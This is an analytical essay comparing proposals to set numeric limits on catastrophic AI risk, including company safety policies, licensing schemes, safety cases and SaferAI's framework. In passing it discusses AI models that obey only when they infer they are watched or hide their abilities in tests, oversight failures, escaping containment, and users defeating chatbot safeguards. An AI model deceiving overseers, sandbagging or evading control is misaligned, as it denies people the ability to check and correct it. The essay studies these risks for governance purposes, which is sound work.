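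A limit matters more once a company has spent heavily on a model, because the company then has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable, whatever it is. Setting the limit beforehand makes this harder and gives the estimate a consequence, so the company can't ignore it. A limit also lets regulators set the acceptable risk and leave companies to find the cheapest safeguards, instead of writing safeguard rules that may soon be out of date.

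The most serious objection to letting a risk estimate decide a release is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably yet. There are few past incidents to draw on, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and with what resources. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection, so they want the estimate only to inform the decision.

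They also accept that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, since a company that can't dispute the limit can still dispute how much risk its model poses. One remedy they suggest is to divide a biological attack into stages, from the idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it, and to have different people estimate each stage so that no single assessor controls the result. However, the stages are not independent. A group that can acquire a pathogen is probably also better than average at growing it, so each assessor would have to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded.

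Another objection is that AI resembles electricity, which has countless uses that no supplier could foresee or should have to answer for. The authors reply that the law already handles this by limiting which consequences count. It could count attacks that people carry out with a model, for example, but not job losses caused by AI. They think restrictions on developers are most justified where a single event could do great harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user.

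### Choosing Y

The template leaves the hardest number blank. Whoever fills it in has to decide how to weigh lives against scientific progress and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, though they don't state them.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate body to set the risk limit because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. A company receives the revenue from a release but would bear only part of the damage, so it has a reason to choose a lenient limit. Koessler and colleagues want companies to set their own limits if regulators don't act.

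Under these proposals, regulators should start a public discussion of acceptable risk, compare limits across industries or do their own cost-benefit analysis, and help improve estimation methods. If regulators make limits binding, they will have to check the companies' figures and may have to produce their own. A regulator can lack the staff for this work even if it is the right body to choose the limit.

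The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies between industries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so copying a limit from another industry would not settle what the limit for AI should be. The limit's scope matters as much as its size. A limit that covers a single year would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build. A company could also make its risks look smaller by dividing them. If it applied the limit of 0.1 percentage points separately to attacks on ten regional grids, it could add nearly a full percentage point of risk in total while staying within the limit for each grid.

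The choice of baseline creates a similar problem. If a company may include the risk from models it expects competitors to release, its own contribution appears smaller. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Karnofsky's case for rough commitments

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) is less hopeful about estimates. Like Touzet and colleagues, he contrasts the limited set of accidents at a nuclear plant with AI's open-ended list of possible harms. To estimate the risk from chemical and biological weapons alone, a developer would need to know which people a model could help, with which weapons and by how much.

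When Karnofsky wrote, the systems that worried him were hypothetical and there were no incidents to count. He thought that well-grounded numbers might remain out of reach until dangerous systems existed, and that mature risk management could take decades, as it had in other industries. Part of this has since changed. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so developers now have such models to test.

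Karnofsky wants companies to treat safety policies as they treat software, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Some people would delay AI development because the field is immature, and others would delay regulation for the same reason, but he finds both options unappealing. His examples are "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability. Google DeepMind called its first policy exploratory, and OpenAI called its own risk levels speculative.

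The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, published the article that December. In it, Karnofsky responds to critics who had complained that these policies were vague. He says the realistic alternative was no risk management at all until the science improved. He suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. He concedes that the companies were not doing very well by that standard, since they had published few revisions.

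He is more cautious about governments, because every change to a law starts a new political fight. Governments have other options that don't involve a numeric limit. They could require companies to publish safety practices with features such as outside audits, while leaving the details to the companies. They could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or guide courts on how to handle lawsuits over AI harms.

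Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One of the three GovAI authors also has a spouse with shares in a frontier developer. Karnofsky's proposal leaves more to the companies' discretion, though these interests don't make either argument wrong.

### Is a capability threshold too high or too low?

If a capability threshold is too high, models just below it are too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Judging whether a threshold is too high therefore requires a limit on acceptable danger and some estimate of how dangerous those models are. Without them, critics who disagree about whether the threshold is too high or too low have no way to settle the argument.

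Some evidence would help test a threshold even without a risk estimate. If people did serious damage with the help of a model below the threshold, the threshold was probably too high. For a catastrophe, this evidence would come too late, but smaller incidents and near misses would provide some sooner. If novices did no better at a dangerous task with a model above the threshold than without it, the threshold would look too low. Such evidence can rule out very bad thresholds, but many others would be consistent with it.

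Koessler and colleagues observe that companies choosing thresholds mostly ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, and pay less attention to how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict. If only two groups a year attacked the grid instead of 20, and half of them still got help from the model, it could add ten times as much to each group's chance of success for the same total risk. A developer that never estimated the number of attackers would have no reason to set different thresholds for the two cases.

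The problem has already arisen in automated research, where METR accepted Anthropic's rating of "low" but thought that the company's models might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have set the threshold too low, or it may have sensibly set it to give early warning. To tell which, a reviewer would need to know roughly how much risk Anthropic expected at the threshold.

### What a poor estimate can settle

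A rough estimate helps a developer decide whether to release a model only when the likely error is smaller than the estimate's distance from the limit. If the grid estimate of 0.4 points could be ten times too high or too low, it can't show whether the model meets a limit of 0.1 points, and a developer that treated it as exact would be worse informed than one that admitted it didn't know. With the same error, an estimate of 5 points would still show that the model exceeds the limit, since the true figure would be at least 0.5 points.

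The same applies to comparisons. If a company's cyber threshold seems to allow 1,000 times as much expected harm as its biological threshold, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true ratio is still at least ten. The company should then explain the difference or remove it. If the apparent ratio is only five, the company can't tell which threshold allows more expected harm.

The errors in these examples are honest. If a company lowers its estimates to stay below the limit, a wide range offers no protection, because the whole range may be too low. A poor estimate can therefore make a decision worse, because the company can present a choice it had already made as the result of a calculation. This is a good reason not to base the decision on the figure alone, but it doesn't justify keeping the figure secret, since outsiders can only challenge assumptions they can see.

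Karnofsky's case for iteration seems to support publishing rough numbers too. If companies shouldn't wait for perfect commitments, they probably shouldn't wait for perfect estimates either. A company could publish a poor estimate, label it as preliminary and revise it.

Numeric predictions could also provide feedback, which his approach lacks. A software company learns from its users within days whether a product works, but a company whose safety policy has not yet led to a catastrophe may have a good policy or may have been lucky. It would learn more by predicting smaller, more frequent events. If a developer predicted that ten users a year would get past a safeguard and then detected 40 in a year, it would know that this part of its estimate was at least four times too low. Two suggestions from the 2023 survey, public predictions of incidents and annual comparisons with what happened, would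 produce this kind of evidence.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky continued to favour experiments by companies after he joined Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said that a frontier company can reduce risk by trying out policies that regulators could later make mandatory.

He then led the rewriting of Anthropic's own policy. The company published the first version in September 2023 and the second 13 months later. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic has clearly improved by Karnofsky's test of how often a company revises its policy. Some changes also increased outside scrutiny. In April, for example, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of its Risk Reports.

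In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the rewrite also dropped earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that in 2023 he hoped such policies would force developers to work urgently on safeguards.

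According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, part of Anthropic's explanation was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Koessler and colleagues had worried that risk thresholds would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Capability thresholds appear to create much the same temptation, even though tests of ability are less uncertain than estimates of risk.

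Anthropic also argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This amounts to claiming that the world is safer if Anthropic continues than if it pauses. The claim may be true, but it is close to the reasoning that Koessler and colleagues warned about, in which each company justifies its own risks by pointing to its competitors. To assess it, an outsider would need at least a rough estimate of the risk in both cases, and couldn't get one from the number of times Anthropic has revised its policy.

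## Which proposals would make developers show that risk is below a set limit?

Several proposals would require the developer to show, usually before release, that a model is safe enough, rather than requiring a regulator to show that it is dangerous. They differ widely on what counts as safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives example limits between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a limit of 1 in 100 million a year for human extinction. Two detailed plans for licensing AI companies rely on lists of requirements instead of a numeric limit.

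### Limits for each kind of harm

Under the scheme that Wasil and colleagues propose, a regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each. A company that wanted to develop or deploy a high-risk system would have to show the regulator that its activities keep every risk below the limit. They give example limits for eight risks, purely as illustrations:

| Example limit | Risks |
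|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | An economic shock from automation; an unprecedented concentration of power |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread discrimination; misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions |
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control over AI; other major threats to national security |

These limits are hard to apply because they have no time period. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year, a developer that stays at that limit for 20 years creates a total risk of about 1 in 5,000. If the limit is per model and the developer releases five models a year, the total over 20 years is about 1 in 1,000. Wasil and colleagues cite the US nuclear safety figures as a precedent, though those are goals, not licence conditions.

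To show that it complies, a developer would submit evidence about how the model behaves, how it works internally and how the developer trained it. The regulator could also ask about the developer itself, for example whether thieves could steal the model, whether staff prioritize safety and how quickly managers could respond to an emergency.

One suggested test checks whether a developer can detect hidden deception. Researchers train two models that give the same outputs in a set of situations. One model follows its developer's instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that somebody is paying attention. The developer has to work out which is which by examining only their internal workings. A harder version uses 100 models, and the developer doesn't know how many are deceptive.

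A developer could pass this test without showing that its risk is below the limit of 1 in 100,000. If it classified all 100 models correctly, it could say with 95% confidence only that its method makes mistakes less than about 3% of the time, or 3,000 times in 100,000. That is the error rate of a test, and Wasil and colleagues don't explain how to get from it to a probability of losing control. They acknowledge that the field needs new work, and they wrote in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case. A regulator applying the scheme today would probably have to use its own judgement to decide whether the evidence showed that the risk was below the limit.

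The scheme is still much more demanding than the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

### A ceiling on the risk of extinction

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems are safe before release. Russell (2023) wrote in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that "safe" is too general to serve as a legal requirement, so he asked for proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. Any system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately. He described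 these rules as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and he didn't give a maximum probability.

Russell gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. He said the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He wanted the risk from AI to be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

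At a conference in Munich in January 2026, he argued that before deploying a product, a developer should have to show that the risk of losing control of it is below a strictly defined threshold, according to the journalist Tanit Koch in *Germansplaining*.

A limit of 1 in 100 million is very strict. With about 8 billion people alive, it allows 80 expected deaths a year. Wasil and colleagues' example limit for loss of control would allow 80,000, assuming it is a yearly limit and loss of control would kill everyone.

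In Munich, Russell said that some chief executives put the risk at about 1 in 10, which is 10 million times his ceiling of 1 in 100 million. In New Delhi the following month, he put the discrepancy at "a factor of 10 to 50 million", as reported in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Mint cites a European nuclear limit of 1 in 10 million a year alongside this, but the factor fits Russell's ceiling better, because risks of 10% to 50% are 10 million to 50 million times that ceiling.

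Both comparisons have a problem with units, because the ceiling is an annual rate and the executives usually give no period for their figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, did give one in September 2026, when he estimated the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10% over the next decade, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. This conversion makes the gap ten times smaller, but 1% a year is still a million times Russell's ceiling.

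A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk of extinction. In the same article, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" and says the situation is still manageable. Russell partly agrees about the percentages. He testified that a reliable figure is very difficult to produce, in part because nobody understands how these systems work. He also said he didn't know where some widely quoted estimates came from.

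The two men differ on what follows from this. The lack of a reliable estimate favours the developer if a regulator has to prove danger, but counts against the developer if it has to prove safety. If no developer could show that it met the limit, the rule would in practice ban the most capable systems until the science improved. Russell seems fairly comfortable with this. He told the Senate forum that further progress towards AGI with current levels of safety was an unacceptable risk, and he expects strict rules to push developers into research on making AI predictable. People who think the danger is small will see the same rule as very expensive and based on a guess.

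But the guesses would have to be far too high for the risk to be below the limit. Even if Hubinger's estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 1,000 times the limit.

### The Compton constant

In 2025, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called on companies building superintelligent AI to calculate the probability of losing control of it, which he calls the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a story that is probably untrue, Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he and his colleagues had estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. The supporting study, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), models how often attempts to supervise a more capable AI system would fail.

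Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, but he does not say how high the result may be before a company has to stop. He wants several companies to agree on a standard method and publish comparable results, because he thinks this would create political pressure on them to act. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said. His own calculations gave a 90% chance of such a threat, PC Gamer reported in *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

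The comparison with 1945 is somewhat misleading. Physicists could use measured properties of nitrogen and known laws of physics to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would set off a reaction in the air. AI researchers have no such laws for a system that doesn't exist yet, so a company's Compton constant would depend heavily on which model of supervision it chose. This is a good reason to want a shared method, although companies using the same method could all reach the same wrong answer.

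The Compton constant also describes a single attempt to keep control, whereas companies will make many. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* shows that under repeated supervision, if each failure is permanent, the probability of staying in control falls exponentially with time. If each attempt has a 3 in 100,000 chance of failure, one attempt a month for ten years gives a total risk of about 1 in 280. A limit on the constant would therefore also require a limit on how often companies take the risk.

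### Guaranteed Safe AI

No realistic amount of testing could show that a risk is below 1 in 100 million a year. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Russell and Tegmark, proposes mathematical guarantees instead. Above some level of risk or capability, it would have developers supply evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety.

They use a self-driving car to explain what tests can establish. If the car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This isn't certain, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. The result holds only while conditions stay the same, and they may not, since other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

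Tests of language models are even less reliable, because some users try to defeat the safeguards. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues would build a guarantee from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
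- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

For example, an AI system might design molecules for medical research. The world model would predict how toxic each molecule is to people, and the specification would set a maximum toxicity. The verifier would then prove that the system cannot propose any molecule whose predicted toxicity is above the maximum.

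A full proof will often be infeasible, so the group also accepts a proven upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. In some cases, it would accept an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate as the verifier uses more computing power. A regulator could compare a bound directly with a limit. The group suggests that society could set the limit, ideally after public deliberation, as a curve that gives the maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

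Even a perfect proof applies only to the world model, which may be wrong about the world. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for *n* steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of actually being safe. Suppose the toxicity model is wrong about 1 molecule in 1,000. After 100 molecules, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 90%. To keep the total risk below 1 in 100,000 for the same 100 molecules, the model could be wrong about no more than 1 in 10 million. Someone would have to establish that error rate, presumably by experiment, so the proof doesn't remove the need for evidence about rare failures.

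The parts are harder to build for some tasks than for others. Engineers already write formal specifications for robots that must avoid collisions and for medical device software. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be much harder, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that covers everything people might want in every situation), and place hand-written rules for limited safety properties at 3.

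Critics might object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes these assumptions explicit. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to be useful.

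Their remaining, more ambitious reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow systems, whereas the proposals to limit catastrophic risk mainly concern general-purpose ones.

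### Licences without a probability

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* asks for a licence but not for a risk estimate. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the US Congress to create an independent regulator with three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act;
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud companies that can carry out more than 10¹⁷ operations a second;
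- an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model.

To get a training licence, a developer would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. The only numbers in the plan are measures of computation.

ControlAI uses the phrase "unacceptable risk thresholds" for a list of prohibited abilities. For example, AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments or improve other AI systems. These are capability thresholds, so the regulator would only have to decide whether a system has a prohibited ability, not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They would forbid a system that improves other AI systems even if its developer could show that the risk was tiny. A board of experts would define the thresholds, so it could perhaps add a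 numeric risk limit later.

*Certified Safe* describes the approval process in more detail. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation before training a very large model. The authorisation would cover the training timetable, the expected growth in the model's abilities, and safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" specifying how the developer may release it and which precautions must continue afterwards.

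A product can pass every required test and still be dangerous if the requirements leave out an important hazard. In 1937, a US drug company sold a liquid medicine for sore throats after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was toxic. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The disaster led Congress to require evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug. *Certified Safe* uses the case to argue for similar rules for AI.

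A numeric limit on total risk would in principle cover dangers that nobody had listed. But *Certified Safe* finds no reliable way to assign probabilities to most large-scale AI harms. Two of the five main obstacles it identifies are closely related to this problem: specifying a complete set of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, and designing reliable experiments to show that the model meets each one.

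The scheme applies numbers to narrower claims that a developer can make in advance and then check. The clearest example is the growth of a model's abilities. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 65%. The regulator would learn that this training run is hard to predict, and could demand more frequent tests or a pause without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A requirement could also set a figure for one safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter must block.

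### How confident can a safety case make a regulator?

Many of the proposals would have developers meet their burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports these with evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

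Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, and they want developers to use the results of risk models in their safety cases. But readers can express their confidence in a safety case's main claim as a probability. Other industries normally assess this confidence as part of a safety case.

The claim that a model cannot help anyone black out a power grid might depend on several smaller claims, such as that the tests cover the skills an attacker needs, that the testers got the model's best performance, that the model didn't hide its abilities, and that the results apply to real networks. If there are ten such claims, all of them necessary, and a reviewer is 99% confident in each, their confidence in the whole argument is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 50 claims, it would be about 61%. A longer and more careful safety case can therefore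 look less convincing than a short one because it states more of its assumptions.

This calculation assumes that the claims are independent, and they usually aren't. If the model hid its abilities in one test, for example, it probably did so in others. When claims tend to be false together like this, confidence in the whole argument is higher than 90%. For ten necessary claims at 99% each, it is 99% if a single flaw would make all ten false and nothing else could make any of them false. It is exactly 90% if no two claims could be false together. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the most pessimistic answer possible in this case.

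But assuming independence is optimistic for safeguards that back each other up, as it was for the reactor's emergency and reserve cooling. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of several AI models that screen for malicious requests but may all miss the same ones. A reviewer who assumes independence throughout a safety case may therefore be too pessimistic about its argument and too optimistic about its safeguards. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

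Reviewers can avoid the assumption by judging how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true, as assessors would have to do for the stages of a biological attack. Multiplying the ten answers then gives the probability that all ten claims are true. But reviewers have to answer some strange questions, such as how likely the tenth claim is if the other nine are true.

Confidence in an argument is also different from the risk of harm. Suppose a regulator limits the risk of a model causing a catastrophe to 1 in 100,000. A developer claims that its model's risk is at most 1 in a million, and the regulator is 90% confident in this claim. For the overall risk to be within the limit, the risk if the claim is false would have to be below about 1 in 11,000. The model may well be that safe even if the claim is false, but the developer's argument may contain no evidence of this.

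Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to attach numbers to an argument that a model cannot help with cyber attacks. They found this "challenging", but also found that working through the estimates can improve the safety case, probably partly because rough numbers make its weak points easier to see. If a reviewer is 99.5% confident in each of nine claims and 90% confident in the tenth, confidence in the whole argument is about 86%. Raising the tenth to 95% brings this to about 91%, a larger gain than the developer would get by proving the other nine beyond doubt. Barrett and colleagues also propose a way for developers to decide which possible flaws in an argument to investigate first.

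The probabilities came from a version of the Delphi technique in which language models replace the human experts, a change meant to make the estimates easier to reproduce. Another reviewer can repeat the process at less expense than consulting a panel of specialists, and can more easily inspect the reasoning. But language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds.

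Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI have drifted too far from established practice. In one, they found evidence attached directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyber attack, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They also object that AI researchers mostly treat the safety case as a justification for releasing a finished model. In aerospace, engineers build the case from the start of the design, and they rely on their design decisions as well as the final tests. A case written only at the end may become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

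A numeric target could make this worse. A developer that must reach 95% confidence with ten claims can calculate that each claim needs about 99.5%, and may be tempted to simply report that figure for each one.

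## What does SaferAI's framework require?

SaferAI, a non-profit institute, wants frontier developers to set a numeric limit on risk before they train a model, and to work back from that limit to the test scores and safeguards that would keep the model within it. A company could adopt this framework on its own, whereas ControlAI's licensing plan would need an act of Congress. So far no company has come close to adopting SaferAI's framework. When SaferAI researchers scored 12 developers' published safety policies in 2025, the highest score was 34%.

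### From a complaint to a framework

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, Siméon Campos criticized the whole approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He argued that risk management means showing that risks are below a level already defined as acceptable. In his view, a company that can't show this has failed, even if that's because nobody understands the system well enough.

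Campos complained that the policies went straight to signs of risk, such as particular abilities, without stating what probability of catastrophe was acceptable. One suggested threshold was whether most people with a life-sciences degree could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% could. He wanted a criterion such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. He gave no time period, and this criterion would allow at least 80,000 expected deaths, but people could at least debate whether that risk was acceptable.

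He also found that the policies included no systematic search for risks, and he objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company keep going if it considers itself safer than its rivals. He expected every leading developer to find a reason it had to stay at the frontier. Anthropic's 2026 argument against slowing down unilaterally fits this prediction.

Campos proposed a test of Anthropic's policy. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists to assess a model at "ASL-3", the policy's label for a certain level of dangerous ability and the safeguards that go with it. The panel would estimate how likely a foreign government was to steal the model in a year, and how likely a stolen copy was to leak or help somebody build a biological weapon. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that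 such a model would cause human extinction, and their answers were several times above 1% and went up to 5%. A few acquaintances are a poor sample, so there is good reason to convene the panel.

Other people in the field were more hopeful. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that even preliminary policies reduce risk, because they create urgency about safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards aren't ready. But it agrees with Campos that voluntary policies can't replace regulation.

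SaferAI researchers turned the complaint into a proposal in the essay *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. They describe a conversation they say they often had. One person thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. Another puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% with the planned safeguards, and finds this acceptable because holding back seems at least as risky. The two disagree about the probability and about how much risk is tolerable, and testing the model's abilities can't settle the second question.

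The researchers conclude that any company that picks a capability threshold has implicitly set a limit on risk. This is slightly too strong, because a company can accept whatever risk remains at its threshold without having a figure in mind. The researchers suspect that some companies make private estimates but don't disclose them because numbers "seem unserious".

### Finding the risks and setting the limit

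*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, February 2025) sets out the full procedure. A developer starts from published lists of AI risks and may exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer's staff and outside testers then look for unlisted risks, a process called open-ended red-teaming.

For example, testers might find that a new model can work with very long documents. A model that learned no dangerous biology in training could then learn it from papers a user pastes in, and the developer would have to revise its assessment. For the most severe and probable risks, the developer writes scenarios that trace the measurable steps from the model's abilities to the harm, much as a nuclear engineer draws an event tree.

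The developer then sets a risk threshold, which SaferAI calls a "risk tolerance", in one of two forms. The preferred form combines probability and severity over a period, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage a year. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer may describe a scenario in words and limit only its probability. As an illustration, Campos and colleagues give a limit of a 10% chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is lenient, because over ten years it would allow about a 65% chance of at least one such event.

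In SaferAI's framework, the preferred form of a risk limit is a product of probability and severity, but the template can also be read another way. For example, a limit of a 1% chance a year of losing $500 million could be read as a product, which caps the expected loss at $5 million a year. A 1 in 100,000 chance a year of losing $500 billion would then be just as acceptable. The same limit could also be read as a cap on the chance of losing $500 million or more. That would permit a 1% chance a year of losing $500 billion, which is an expected loss 1,000 times larger. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by setting a separate limit for each size of loss, like the curve that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

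Like Koessler and colleagues, Campos and colleagues would have companies set their own risk limits only until regulators do so. Each company should consult the public, publish its limit and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The company can then divide the limit among different types of risk. For example, a developer that wants a model to be better at coding could give cyber attacks a larger share and accept less risk of other kinds.

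Dividing the budget between companies is harder. Campos and colleagues define the limit as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, but they don't say how much of it each developer may use. A commenter on *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* warned that openly released models may catch up with the leading companies' models within a few years, so a harm that careful companies prevent could happen anyway.

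### Pairs of thresholds

Nobody can measure a yearly chance of catastrophe directly, so the developer translates the limit into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of danger, usually a score on a test of ability. It can also come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. Campos and colleagues want KCIs for three kinds of safeguard:

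- containment, which makes the model hard to steal and keeps it from escaping, and which the developer can express as a security level;
- deployment measures, which the developer might track by counting how often users get past the safeguards each month;
- assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model able to cause harm won't do so, such as the share of its internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer.

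The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain score, its safeguards must reach a certain level. It uses scenarios to connect each pair to the limit. For example, a panel of experts could work out which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points. A test built from such tasks would give some indication of harm, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't.

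Once the developer has these connections, any two of the limit, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice the safeguards are often fixed and the developer has to restrain the model's abilities. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the framework requires development to stop until they can.

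This is stricter than the advice of Koessler and colleagues, who would let a company override an estimate it had good reason to distrust. Both proposals use a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, which then guide everyday decisions. SaferAI adds a measured standard for the safeguards and removes much of the company's discretion when it misses that standard.

### From a yearly loss to a security level

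Campos and colleagues give one fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of "economic damages below $500M below 1% per year". They presumably mean that the chance of losing $500 million or more must stay below 1% a year, although the wording literally limits the chance of smaller losses.

SaferAI doesn't show how it gets from the limit to the security level, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose misuse by ordinary customers adds a 0.2% chance a year of a $500 million attack. The limit then leaves 0.8% for attacks by people who steal the model and run it without safeguards. Suppose also that a stolen model with a Cybench score of 60% would have a 20% chance of leading to such an attack within the year. The yearly chance of theft can then be at most 0.8% divided by 20%, or 4%.

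| Security level | Chance of theft in a year | Total chance of a $500 million attack | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.2% | No |
| 2 | 15% | 3.2% | No |
| 3 | 3% | 0.8% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.3% | Yes |

Level 3 is the lowest that works. Suppose a better model scores 80%, and a stolen copy would lead to an attack half the time. At level 3 the total would be 1.7%, so the developer would need level 4. If the developer could only reach level 3, it would have to stop at a model whose theft would lead to an attack at most about 27% of the time.

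The answer depends heavily on the 20%, which no test measures. If the true figure for the first model were 60%, the total at level 3 would be 2%, twice the limit. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that connecting abilities to risks this way is still difficult and will require better methods. SaferAI has since worked on a method for calculating such figures.

A yearly limit also obscures how risk can build up over time, since a thief still has the model in later years. With a 3% chance of theft each year, there is a 14% chance that somebody has stolen the model after five years. If a stolen copy were still as dangerous by then, the chance of an attack in the fifth year would be about 3%, three times the limit, even though the developer had stayed at level 3 throughout. Better defences might have made the old model less useful to attackers, but the developer would have to include that effect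 in its scenario.

### Why most of the work comes before training

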